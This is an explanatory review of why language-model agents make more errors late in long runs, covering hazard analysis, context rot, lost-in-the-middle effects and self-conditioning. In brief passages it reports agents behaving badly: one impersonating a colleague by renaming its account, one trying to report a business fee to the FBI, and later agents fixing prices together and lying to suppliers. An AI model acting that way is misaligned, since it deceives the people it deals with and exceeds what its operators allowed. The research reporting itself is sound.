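# Why language-model agents make more errors late in long runs

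## What it means for an agent's error rate to rise during a run

A language-model agent is a computer program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and letting it use tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. People use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse data. A run is one attempt at a task, and it can take hundreds of steps. Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, and much of the trouble becomes apparent late in the run. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the model becomes less reliable as a run gets longer. Others think every step carries about the same risk, and long runs fail more often because they contain more steps.

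### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory and permissions, and the user's request. The model reads this text and produces either a closing message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. After a tool request, the harness runs the command and adds both the request and the tool output to the end of the text. The model then rereads the whole text and produces its next output. Each pass through this cycle is called a step.

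The text that the model reads is its context. Only the context and the agent's changes to files and other systems carry over from one step to the next, so the harness keeps adding to the context. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. If the opening text has 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each step adds 1,000, the model reads 109,000 tokens at step 100, most of them its own past outputs and the results of its tool calls. Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. In Codex, the context grows until its token count passes a threshold, and then Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

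### Hazard, survival curve and error rate per step

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, has the vocabulary for this problem. The hazard at a step is the chance that the first error comes at that step, given that none has come before. The survival curve shows, for each step, the share of runs that have got that far without an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write down the link between the two. If $h_t$ is the hazard at step $t$, the share of runs that survive $N$ steps is

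$$S_N = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_N).$$

The estimated hazard at step 40 is the fraction of runs reaching that step without an error that then make their first error there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. At each step the agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one, and taking the small reward counted as an error. The agent faced the same choice at every step, so hazards at different steps are easier to compare than in most real tasks, where the steps vary more.

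Suppose a run has 100 steps and a single error makes it fail. If the hazard is 1% at every step, $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of runs survive. If the hazard instead climbs evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, about 13% survive.

| | Constant hazard of 1% | Hazard climbing from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail in steps 1–50 | 39% | 53% |
| Runs that fail in steps 51–100 | 24% | 34% |
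| Runs that survive all 100 steps | 37% | 13% |
| Of the runs that survive step 50, share that fail later | 39% | 72% |

With the constant hazard, more runs fail in the first fifty steps than in the last fifty, because fewer runs are left to fail. Almost a quarter of all runs still fail in the second half, though every step is equally risky. Late failures therefore don't prove that the hazard is increasing, and a surplus of early failures doesn't rule it out, because the climbing hazard also produces more failures in the first half. The last row, which counts only the runs still intact at step 50, shows the difference between the two cases.

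The error rate per step is a different measure. It is the chance of an error at a given step, whether or not earlier steps went wrong, and it can rise while the hazard stays flat. At step $t$ a run is either still clean, with probability $S_{t-1}$, or it already contains an error. If $c_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$ in a run that already contains one, the error rate per step is

$$e_t = S_{t-1}\,h_t + (1-S_{t-1})\,c_t.$$

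As the run goes on, $S_{t-1}$ shrinks and the weight shifts from $h_t$ to $c_t$. If runs that already contain an error are more error-prone than clean ones, the error rate rises even if $h_t$ and $c_t$ stay constant. In the extreme case, where one error makes every later step wrong, a constant 1% hazard gives an error rate of 1% at step 1, 39% at step 50 and 63% at step 100.

Real agents are less extreme, but they do make errors in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied runs in which annotators had marked each step as correct or incorrect. In computer-use tasks the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In software engineering the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Suppose the computer-use figures held at every position in the run, and that the first step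 also went wrong 5.3% of the time. The error rate per step would then be 5.3% at step 1, 8.1% at step 2 and about 11% from step 6 onwards, while the hazard stayed at 5.3% throughout. (Part of the gap between 5.3% and 58.1% may come from hard tasks, which produce errors on both sides of any given step, so the figures do not measure how much one error causes the next.)

A fall in accuracy per step does not by itself show that the hazard is rising. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. But those averages include steps from runs that had already gone wrong, and the paper also reports that agents rarely recovered after an error. A constant hazard would therefore produce a similar decline. Showing that the hazard rises would require looking only at runs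 that were still free of errors when they reached the last third.

### What can imitate a rising hazard

An increasing hazard, in the sense that matters here, is one that is higher at later steps than at earlier steps of equal difficulty within the same run. Three things can look like one:

- later steps that are harder than earlier ones;
- early faults that someone notices only late;
- runs that are long because they went wrong.

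The condition of equal difficulty is hard to meet because an agent does different work at different points in a run. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, setup faults, such as assuming that a missing tool was installed, clustered early, while late steps had more faults in checking the work and declaring it finished. If checking a repair is harder than opening a file, errors will be more frequent towards the end, even for an agent that starts fresh at that point. Comparing long tasks with short ones does not remove the problem, because a long task can be harder from its first step. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on short tasks ended before the model had completed a single subtask, compared with 25% on very long tasks. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that mixing easy and hard tasks can also mislead in the other direction, by making a constant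 hazard look like a falling one.

Studies have found that agents' errors often come to light well after they are made. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and dated the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were about step 7, step 12 and step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In one run, a command at step 2 was supposed to move the agent into a code repository but did nothing and gave no error. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong directory, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Dating the failure by that message would make an early error look like a late one. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in failed runs by teams of agents, where the original fault came at a median of 18% of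 the way through the run. A language model annotated those runs and no human checked the records, although its dates fell within one step of separate human labels in 59% of cases.

This delay can make the risk of collapse rise during a run even when the underlying chances are constant. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model in which a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error in it has a 5% chance per step of collapsing. If agents never recover, the hazard of the first error stays at 3%, but the hazard of collapse rises. It is zero at the first step, because no run contains an error yet, about 1% at step 11, and 2.5% at step 51, after which it approaches 3%. A researcher who records only collapses would see risk growing with every step, though no step is more error-prone than another. It therefore matters whether a study counts errors or failures,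 especially since agents can recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one.

Run length is also partly a result of failure, because an agent in trouble often keeps trying, while one that succeeds stops. Wang and colleagues retell a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague for the location of a repository. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs by three coding agents were on average between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Failed runs were also longer in three of the four sets of tasks in *AgentProcessBench* (2026). In the fourth, a round ends as soon as the model does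 anything other than call a tool, so a failing agent has little chance to continue.

If failing runs last longer than successful ones, they distort any plot of errors against step number. Suppose half of all runs finish cleanly at step 30, while the other half go wrong at step 10 and continue until step 80. Every step after the thirtieth then comes from a run that was already in trouble, so the error rate looks high in late steps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks and found that the link between length and failure depends heavily on which runs are compared. For a given agent, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, partly because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. Among runs on the same task, the relation reversed. But that comparison sets different agents against each other, and a better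 agent may take more steps because it tests its work more thoroughly.

### Why the shape of the hazard matters

How the hazard changes during a run affects where to put checks, which take time and money whether a person or a program does them. With a constant hazard of 1%, a run with no errors so far has a 9.6% chance of going wrong in the next ten steps, at any point in the run, so the hazard gives no reason to check late steps more often than early ones. If the hazard climbs from 1% to 3% over 100 steps, that chance is about 10% for the first ten steps and 26% for the last ten, so late checks catch more errors. Maintenance engineers face the same choice with parts that wear out. In a worked case in *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019), the best interval between inspections is 3.3 time units when all the parts are new, and very short when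 they are close to failing. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) derives evenly spaced checks for processes whose steps are all alike, though its argument is based on how information about early steps fades by the end of the process, not on the hazard.

### Five views

By step 80 of a run, the context is longer than it was at step 8. It usually holds more of the agent's own mistakes and more old tool outputs, and more text separates the latest step from the original instructions. All of this grows together as the agent loop turns, which makes the possible causes hard to separate by watching ordinary runs. There are five main views:

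- Length itself is the cause: models lose accuracy as the context grows, even when the task stays the same (context rot), and they make poorer use of information in the middle of a long context than at its start or end (lost in the middle).
- Mistakes breed mistakes: a model becomes more likely to err when its context contains its own earlier errors, a tendency that researchers call self-conditioning.
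- Goals and instructions lose their hold, so that the agent's behaviour moves away from what the user asked for (goal drift).
- Old tool outputs and failed attempts clutter the history and get in the way of the information that the next step needs.
- The hazard does not rise at all, and late failures are accumulated chance or early faults that surface late; Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version, a constant hazard.

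## The view that length itself is the cause: context rot and lost-in-the-middle

At step 80 of a run, a language model processes its context just as it would if a user had pasted the same 89,000 tokens into a new conversation. If models answer less accurately when the prompt is long, agents will be less accurate at late steps, even if every earlier step went well and the next one is no harder than the first. This is the strongest argument for length as the cause, and researchers can test its premise without running an agent. To measure context rot, they pad a task's prompt and check whether accuracy falls.

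### How attention spreads

Most language models are transformers, which fetch information from earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To produce the next token, each of the model's attention heads (small units that work in parallel) gives every token so far a score for how relevant it looks. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the information from all the tokens in those proportions. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its weight is

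$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Attention weights add up to 1 across the whole context, so each added token takes a little weight from the others. Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs, and its score is 8 points higher than every other token's. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 75% of the weight. Among 10,000 it gets 23%, and among 100,000 only 3%. To keep its share, its lead would have to grow by 2.3 points each time the context became ten times as long. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to sharpen their scores, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

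Text that resembles the right passage does far more harm than unrelated text. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, another 1,000 irrelevant tokens would lower the right token's share from 75% to 60%, while just four tokens that score 1 point below the right one would lower it to 36%. An agent that repairs software constantly collects near-matches because it reopens the same file after each edit, and only the latest version is correct.

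Position matters too, partly because each token in these models can draw only on the text before it. When the model processes a file at step 10, the text that will show which line matters at step 60 doesn't exist yet, so the model can't encode that line as important. Training may also contribute. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) hypothesizes that models underuse parts of a long text because training doesn't teach them well enough that crucial information can appear at any position.

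### Lost in the middle

The classic experiment on position is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which dates from when contexts were much shorter. *Lost in the Middle* tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, giving them 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each. One passage contained the answer, and the others were those that a search program ranked as most relevant among passages without it. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all it scored 56.1%, slightly higher than when the answer came tenth.

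The results also allow a rough comparison of length with position. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it read only the right passage. Its score fell to 76.8% when nine other passages followed the right one, and to 75.8% when nineteen did. Going from 10 passages to 20 lowered accuracy more when the right passage was in the middle, from 61.2% when it was fifth of 10 to 53.8% when it was tenth of 20.

In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked models to look up one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs of codes. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at the worst position in the longest list. When the request appeared before the list as well as after it, the model got every answer right. This supports the idea that models handle text better when the request comes first, although repeating the request barely changed the results on the Wikipedia questions. Agents can rarely benefit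 from this method because they read most tool outputs before it is clear what they will later need from them.

The dip in the middle varies between models and tasks. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best with the most recent text, and often used information in the middle more easily than information at the start. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, extra training on questions whose answers depended on short segments within long texts largely removed the dip in a 7-billion-parameter model. The dip therefore seems to be due more to insufficient training than to a fixed limit of transformers.

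For agents, the bias toward recent text may matter more than the weaker use of text in the middle of the context. The run in the first section starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step. A file that the agent reads at step 10 is the last thing in the context at step 11. By step 100 it is only 18% of the way in, with 89,000 newer tokens after it. Any fact that the agent learns early gets further from the favoured end of the context as the run continues.

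### Chroma's test of 18 models

Liu and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date. Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) reported tests of 18 newer ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less text to process. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts harm performance, though it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

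In the main experiment, Chroma hid a sentence in a text made of essays or research papers and asked models a question about it. Chroma wrote eight versions of the sentence for each kind of text, some close in meaning to the question and some only loosely related, and tested each at eight text lengths and eleven positions. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely related sentences. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster for the loosely related sentences. The question and the hidden sentence stayed the same at every length, so a harder question can't explain the decline. The sentence's position made no notable difference in this task.

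Chroma also planted misleading sentences. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a misleading sentence might report advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the differences between them grew in longer texts. We would expect this if similar passages compete for attention. However, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text at random than when it left the essays intact. Dilution alone predicts no difference, because the number of tokens was the same. Chroma does not offer a mechanism for any of its results.

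A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's chat history with an assistant. Models answered each question twice, once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did better with the short version. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. In an agent, failing to answer may do little harm, because the agent can search again. Confident wrong answers were more typical of the GPT models when misleading sentences were present, and these are more likely to end up in the agent's work.

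In the last experiment, models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest. Every model got worse as the list grew. Copying is more like an agent run than searching is, because the model keeps reading its own output. But this also makes copying a poor test of length alone, because after a mistake the model continues from text that contains it, and that may lead to more mistakes.

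### Length without distraction

In most of these tests, a model could fail because it never found the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule that out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question in short problems. In a separate check, they had two small open models recite the evidence and the question word for word. Mistral 7B still recited a list of 50 numbers exactly 99% of the time, but its accuracy at adding three numbers from that list fell from 68% to 2%. Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of a set of multiple-choice problems both with and without the filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39%.

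Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, the losses were mostly smaller but did not go away. Next they masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it completely. Llama's accuracy on the adding task still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens, and Mistral's score on school mathematics problems fell from 64.5% to 49.4%.

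The masking result is evidence against the idea that accuracy falls only because attention is spread too thin. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so they can't take any from the evidence, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. Du and colleagues connect the loss to a bias that models acquire in training, where some positions are more familiar than others. In another variant, they put the blank spaces first, so the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percentage points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The distance was constant in this variant, but the spaces could compete for attention. Neither variant removes both distance and competition, so the effect that Du and colleagues attribute to length itself may be two effects.

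As a simple remedy, the researchers had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently still do the mathematics, but it could not apply that ability as well in a long context.

Larger models did much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the adding task, 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 points on the mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model fell from 82% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions, but guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on the closed models, and they ran each experiment only once.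 Their evidence that length alone has a large effect therefore comes mainly from two small models from 2024.

### How much of the effect remains

Makers of newer models publish long-context scores, but context rot is hard to estimate from them. Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 include Graphwalks, a test in which the model reads a long list of links between nodes and has to trace them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* that, with a million tokens of text, the model scored 72% for naming the nodes that lead to a given node and 39% for exploring outwards from a node step by step. He also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 85% for finding one of eight similar items in 128,000 tokens.

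A million tokens is far more than the 30,000 at which Llama and Mistral broke down, so the usable length has clearly grown, but a score of 39% still reflects many errors. The score doesn't show how many of them come from length, because, as Chroma points out, a longer Graphwalks text also contains a larger graph, which makes the task harder. Anthropic also changed the scoring to give credit for correct empty answers, so Mowshowitz considers comparisons with older outside scores invalid. Measuring context rot would require testing the same problem at several lengths, as in the experiments by Chroma and by Du and colleagues.

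Both Graphwalks tasks used a million tokens, and the one with more steps of reasoning had the lower score. An agent's work is usually more like that task, since the agent must find several facts and combine them before it acts. A good score on finding one sentence is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the agent will be at step 100.

### An error rate that grows with each step

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, put the idea that reliability fades into a formula. They studied problems in which a model has to keep exact track of something that changes with every operation, such as the order of a row of objects after a series of swaps. In their model the chance of an error at step $d$, given that every earlier step was correct, is

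$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + g\,d,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a base rate and $g$ is the amount added at each step. (The paper writes $g$ as a ratio of two quantities that its data cannot separate.) In the terms of the first section, this is a hazard that rises in a straight line. If the errors up to step $m$ are added up, the base rate contributes $m\epsilon_0$ and the growth contributes $g\,m(m+1)/2$, which gives an upper limit on the share of runs still free of errors:

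$$S_m \le \exp\!\left(-m\,\epsilon_0 - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so even a small $g$ comes to dominate. Take a base rate of 1% and growth of 0.1 percentage points a step:

| Step | Chance of a first error at that step | Runs still clean after it | Runs still clean if the chance stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 86% | 90% |
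| 25 | 3.5% | 56% | 78% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16% | 61% |
| 100 | 11.0% | 0.2% | 37% |

After 10 steps, a growing error rate is hard to tell apart from a constant one. After 50 steps, about 16% of runs are still error-free if the rate grows, compared with 61% if it stays constant. Of the runs that are error-free at step 25, 29% remain so until step 50 if the rate grows, and 78% if it stays constant.

Guo and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. They used puzzles in which GPT-4o had to turn one ordering into another through a series of swaps. It solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. If the error rate had been constant, accuracy would have fallen only to 47% at 30 swaps. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also rejected a constant rate.

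That does not yet show that the hazard rises within a run. The model has to find the right swaps as well as carry them out, so a puzzle with 30 swaps may be harder than one with 10 from the first move. The fit is also based on the share of puzzles solved, and Guo and colleagues did not directly measure error rates after a correct history. They found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, so earlier errors may have caused some of the late ones.

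The evidence partly supports the proposed cause, that attention spreads out as the chain of reasoning grows. In five open models, the spread of attention increased by at least 0.023 bits per step, and accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out (correlations between −0.68 and −0.74). But both change as a chain gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread explains only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention on the key tokens, which they did not measure separately.

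They also cut the context window of Llama 3.3 70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and the depth at which it solved half the puzzles stayed at about 28. The reasoning was much shorter than 8,000 tokens, so the cut removed only unused space. This shows that the size of the window does not matter here, but it does not test the effect of the length of the text in the window.

The fitted numbers do not apply directly to agents, because a step in these puzzles is one move in a chain of written reasoning, while an agent's step ends with a new result from outside the model. An agent that loses track of a file can open it again. When Guo and colleagues gave models access to an exact solver, accuracy on the deeper puzzles was 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% without it.

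### The objection from Vending-Bench

If growing length causes late failures, agents should stop getting worse once their context stops growing. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that many agents broke down well after that point. In their simulation, an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock by e-mail, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. A run can last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens, but the model never sees more than the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The context therefore grows for the first few weeks of simulated time and then stays the same length. The agent can also keep notes in a separate store.

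Most of the runs eventually failed. Typically the agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the expected date, although delivery came later that day. It tried to stock the machine, got an error, and became sidetracked, seldom returning to the task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

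Backlund and Petersson compared when each model's context reached its limit with when its sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached its context limit on day 51 and stopped selling on day 102, while o3-mini reached its limit on day 52 and stopped selling on day 86. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, though its context would not have been full until day 32. The correlation between the two dates across nine models was 0.167. They conclude that growing length can't be the only explanation.

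That conclusion is sound, but length could still be one cause among several. If the daily risk of a breakdown rose until day 51 and then stayed at that higher level, many runs would still break down after day 51. A risk that kept rising after day 51 would count against the length view, but average dates can't show whether that happened. Each average also comes from only five runs, and nine averages are too few for a correlation to settle much. Sales may stop long after the mistake that led to it. A full context also creates a new problem, because each new message pushes the oldest part of the history out of view.

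The result of another experiment in the same paper, however, matches what context rot predicts. Backlund and Petersson limited GPT-4o mini's context to 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with higher limits did worse. But they again ran each setting only five times, and even the agents limited to 10,000 tokens deteriorated over time.

The best models no longer break down in this way on later versions of the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, in which agents run the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. The harness still limits the context, to 69,000 tokens according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, compared with the previous record of $5,478. Andon Labs, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that the best models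 no longer struggle with coherence and that Opus 4.6 stood out for negotiating and setting prices.

The company's newer concerns are about judgement. In a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and reported that the newer Opus 4.8 and Fable did worse. He linked Opus 4.8's decline to Anthropic's removal of training in business skills. The failures he described included price-fixing between agents and lies to suppliers about rival offers. Neither is obviously connected to context length, so the later versions contain neither a repeat of the original objection nor an answer to it. They show that, with a capped context and a good enough model, an agent can work through thousands of messages without the collapses of 2025.

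### What the view predicts

If length is the cause, the hazard should rise even in a run without mistakes, but only while the context keeps growing. In the worked example above, a harness that held the context at its step-50 length would keep the hazard at about 6%, instead of the 11% it would otherwise reach by step 100. In agents like Codex, the hazard should drop each time a shorter version replaces the history, then climb again as the context grows, unless the shorter version leaves out something important. Correcting every past mistake in the history should not stop the climb. An early step should become as error-prone as a late one if an experimenter pads its context with harmless text to the late step's length.

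## The view that mistakes breed mistakes: self-conditioning

On the self-conditioning view, a model's own earlier mistakes lead it to make more. Correcting every past mistake in a run's history should therefore make late steps go better, whereas the other view predicts the opposite. Experiments can separate the two views by comparing a corrected history with an equally long one full of errors.

### Why a model would continue its own mistakes

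Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, and predicting well requires recognizing what kind of text they are reading. For example, another wrong answer is more likely on a worksheet that already has ten wrong answers than on one with ten right answers. An agent's context is largely a record of its own work, so a model that continues a faulty record may add more faults. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, comparing the effect to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The model's past answers, including the wrong ones, also act as examples. Larger models are better at learning from context, so on this account a bigger model would not necessarily be less prone to the effect.

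Copying, a cruder mechanism, could have a similar result. A failed tool call normally stays in the context word for word, next to its error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models were to write a failed call again. The failed call's probability, among four possible calls, rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the failure was in the context. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

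Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. A healed history avoids this by replacing the wrong output with the correct one. The copying effect was weaker in the larger of Gumaan's models, but even those had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use for long runs.

### The running-sum experiment

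Sinha and colleagues tested whether models still make mistakes in long tasks that require no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total, without writing out any reasoning.

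The researchers ran this task 100 times on each of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect over long sequences when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the errors came from also having to keep a running total.

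The researchers checked each turn's total against the model's own previous answer, so that one wrong total would not make every later total count as wrong. If the model outputs 67 when the total should be 57, and the next word is worth −32, then 35 counts as correct. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, as well as carrying old ones forward.

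Either growing length or self-conditioning could explain that fall. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and set the share that were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, so every history had the same number of turns, however many errors it contained.

With a healed history, which contains no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, as the length view predicts. This loss shrank as models got larger, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell steadily as the researchers raised the share of wrong answers in the history. It fell in these three models too, so greater size did not remove the effect of past mistakes.

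This is good evidence that errors in the context cause further errors. The researchers decided where the errors went, so a hard stretch of the task can't have produced both the earlier errors and the later ones. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of length. A hundred turns of one word and one number, plus the dictionary, probably come to a few thousand tokens, so near-perfect accuracy on a healed history doesn't show that the same models would stay accurate with the 109,000 tokens of a coding agent at step 100. Also, if many of the totals in an artificial history don't follow from the words, that is some evidence that the model has misinterpreted the task, and an agent's own history with one mistake in fifty steps contains much less evidence of that kind.

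### Signs of the effect in agents

Agents' tasks are messier, and a mistake can cause later ones without making the model any less reliable. If an agent writes down the wrong file name at step 5, a sensible command at step 6 will open the wrong file. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. They gave models chains of tool calls in which each call used the result of the previous one, and the model had to choose the next tool by whether that result was odd or even. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of its calls correctly when the researchers supplied a correct history at each step, but only 18% when it continued from its own history.

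Most of that gap came from the scoring. A call counted as correct only if it contained the exact value that a faultless run would have reached, and after one mistake the model could not work out that value. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues then rescored each call by whether it was right given the value the model actually had. On this measure, a past mistake cut accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for a second small model, ALLaM 2 7B, with wide margins of error, and self-conditioning can explain only this smaller loss.

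Studies of more realistic agents generally can't make this separation. Wang and colleagues collected several results on how agents behave after an error. In SWE-agent, an early coding agent, GPT-4's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult edits could account for much of that gap. Repeated runs on Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, offer a better comparison because they hold the model and the task constant. In those runs, a call that left the usual path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would deviate too. However, leaving the usual path isn't always a mistake, and after an agent leaves it, the usual next call may no longer make sense.

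Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' annotated records of failed agent runs, searching for cases in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated, text-based home), 33% on WebShop (purchases in a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require research with tools). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Such loops are evidently common, but we can't tell from these percentages how many of the failures were due to self-conditioning, because an agent may also repeat itself when it has no better idea, and the researchers didn't rerun the tasks with the mistakes removed.

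### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Qwen3 models can work with or without this "thinking", so Sinha and colleagues could test them both ways on the running sum. With thinking enabled, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons why reasoning models did not self-condition. These models go through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the text. The setup also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Gemma3 models asked to think step by step still self-conditioned when the history included written-out reasoning. Asking models to recheck their previous total at each turn helped Gemma3 at first,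 but the extra text used up the context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They tested 11 reasoning models on problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, drawn from eight sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model attempted each problem both from scratch and after reading one or two incorrect draft solutions to it. When giving a model drafts, the researchers told it to check each one step by step, say whether it was correct, and then write its own solution. The wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and by much more in some models. The table gives the results for ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, which each model attempted 16 times.

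| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, although Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics. The open models' accuracy fell on most tasks even when the prompt said the draft was incorrect, so their losses did not come only from failing to notice that the drafts were wrong. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly rejected the draft, whereas the Nemotron models largely recovered in those cases. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, models that had read a wrong draft produced solutions closer in structure to that draft than the solutions they wrote from scratch.

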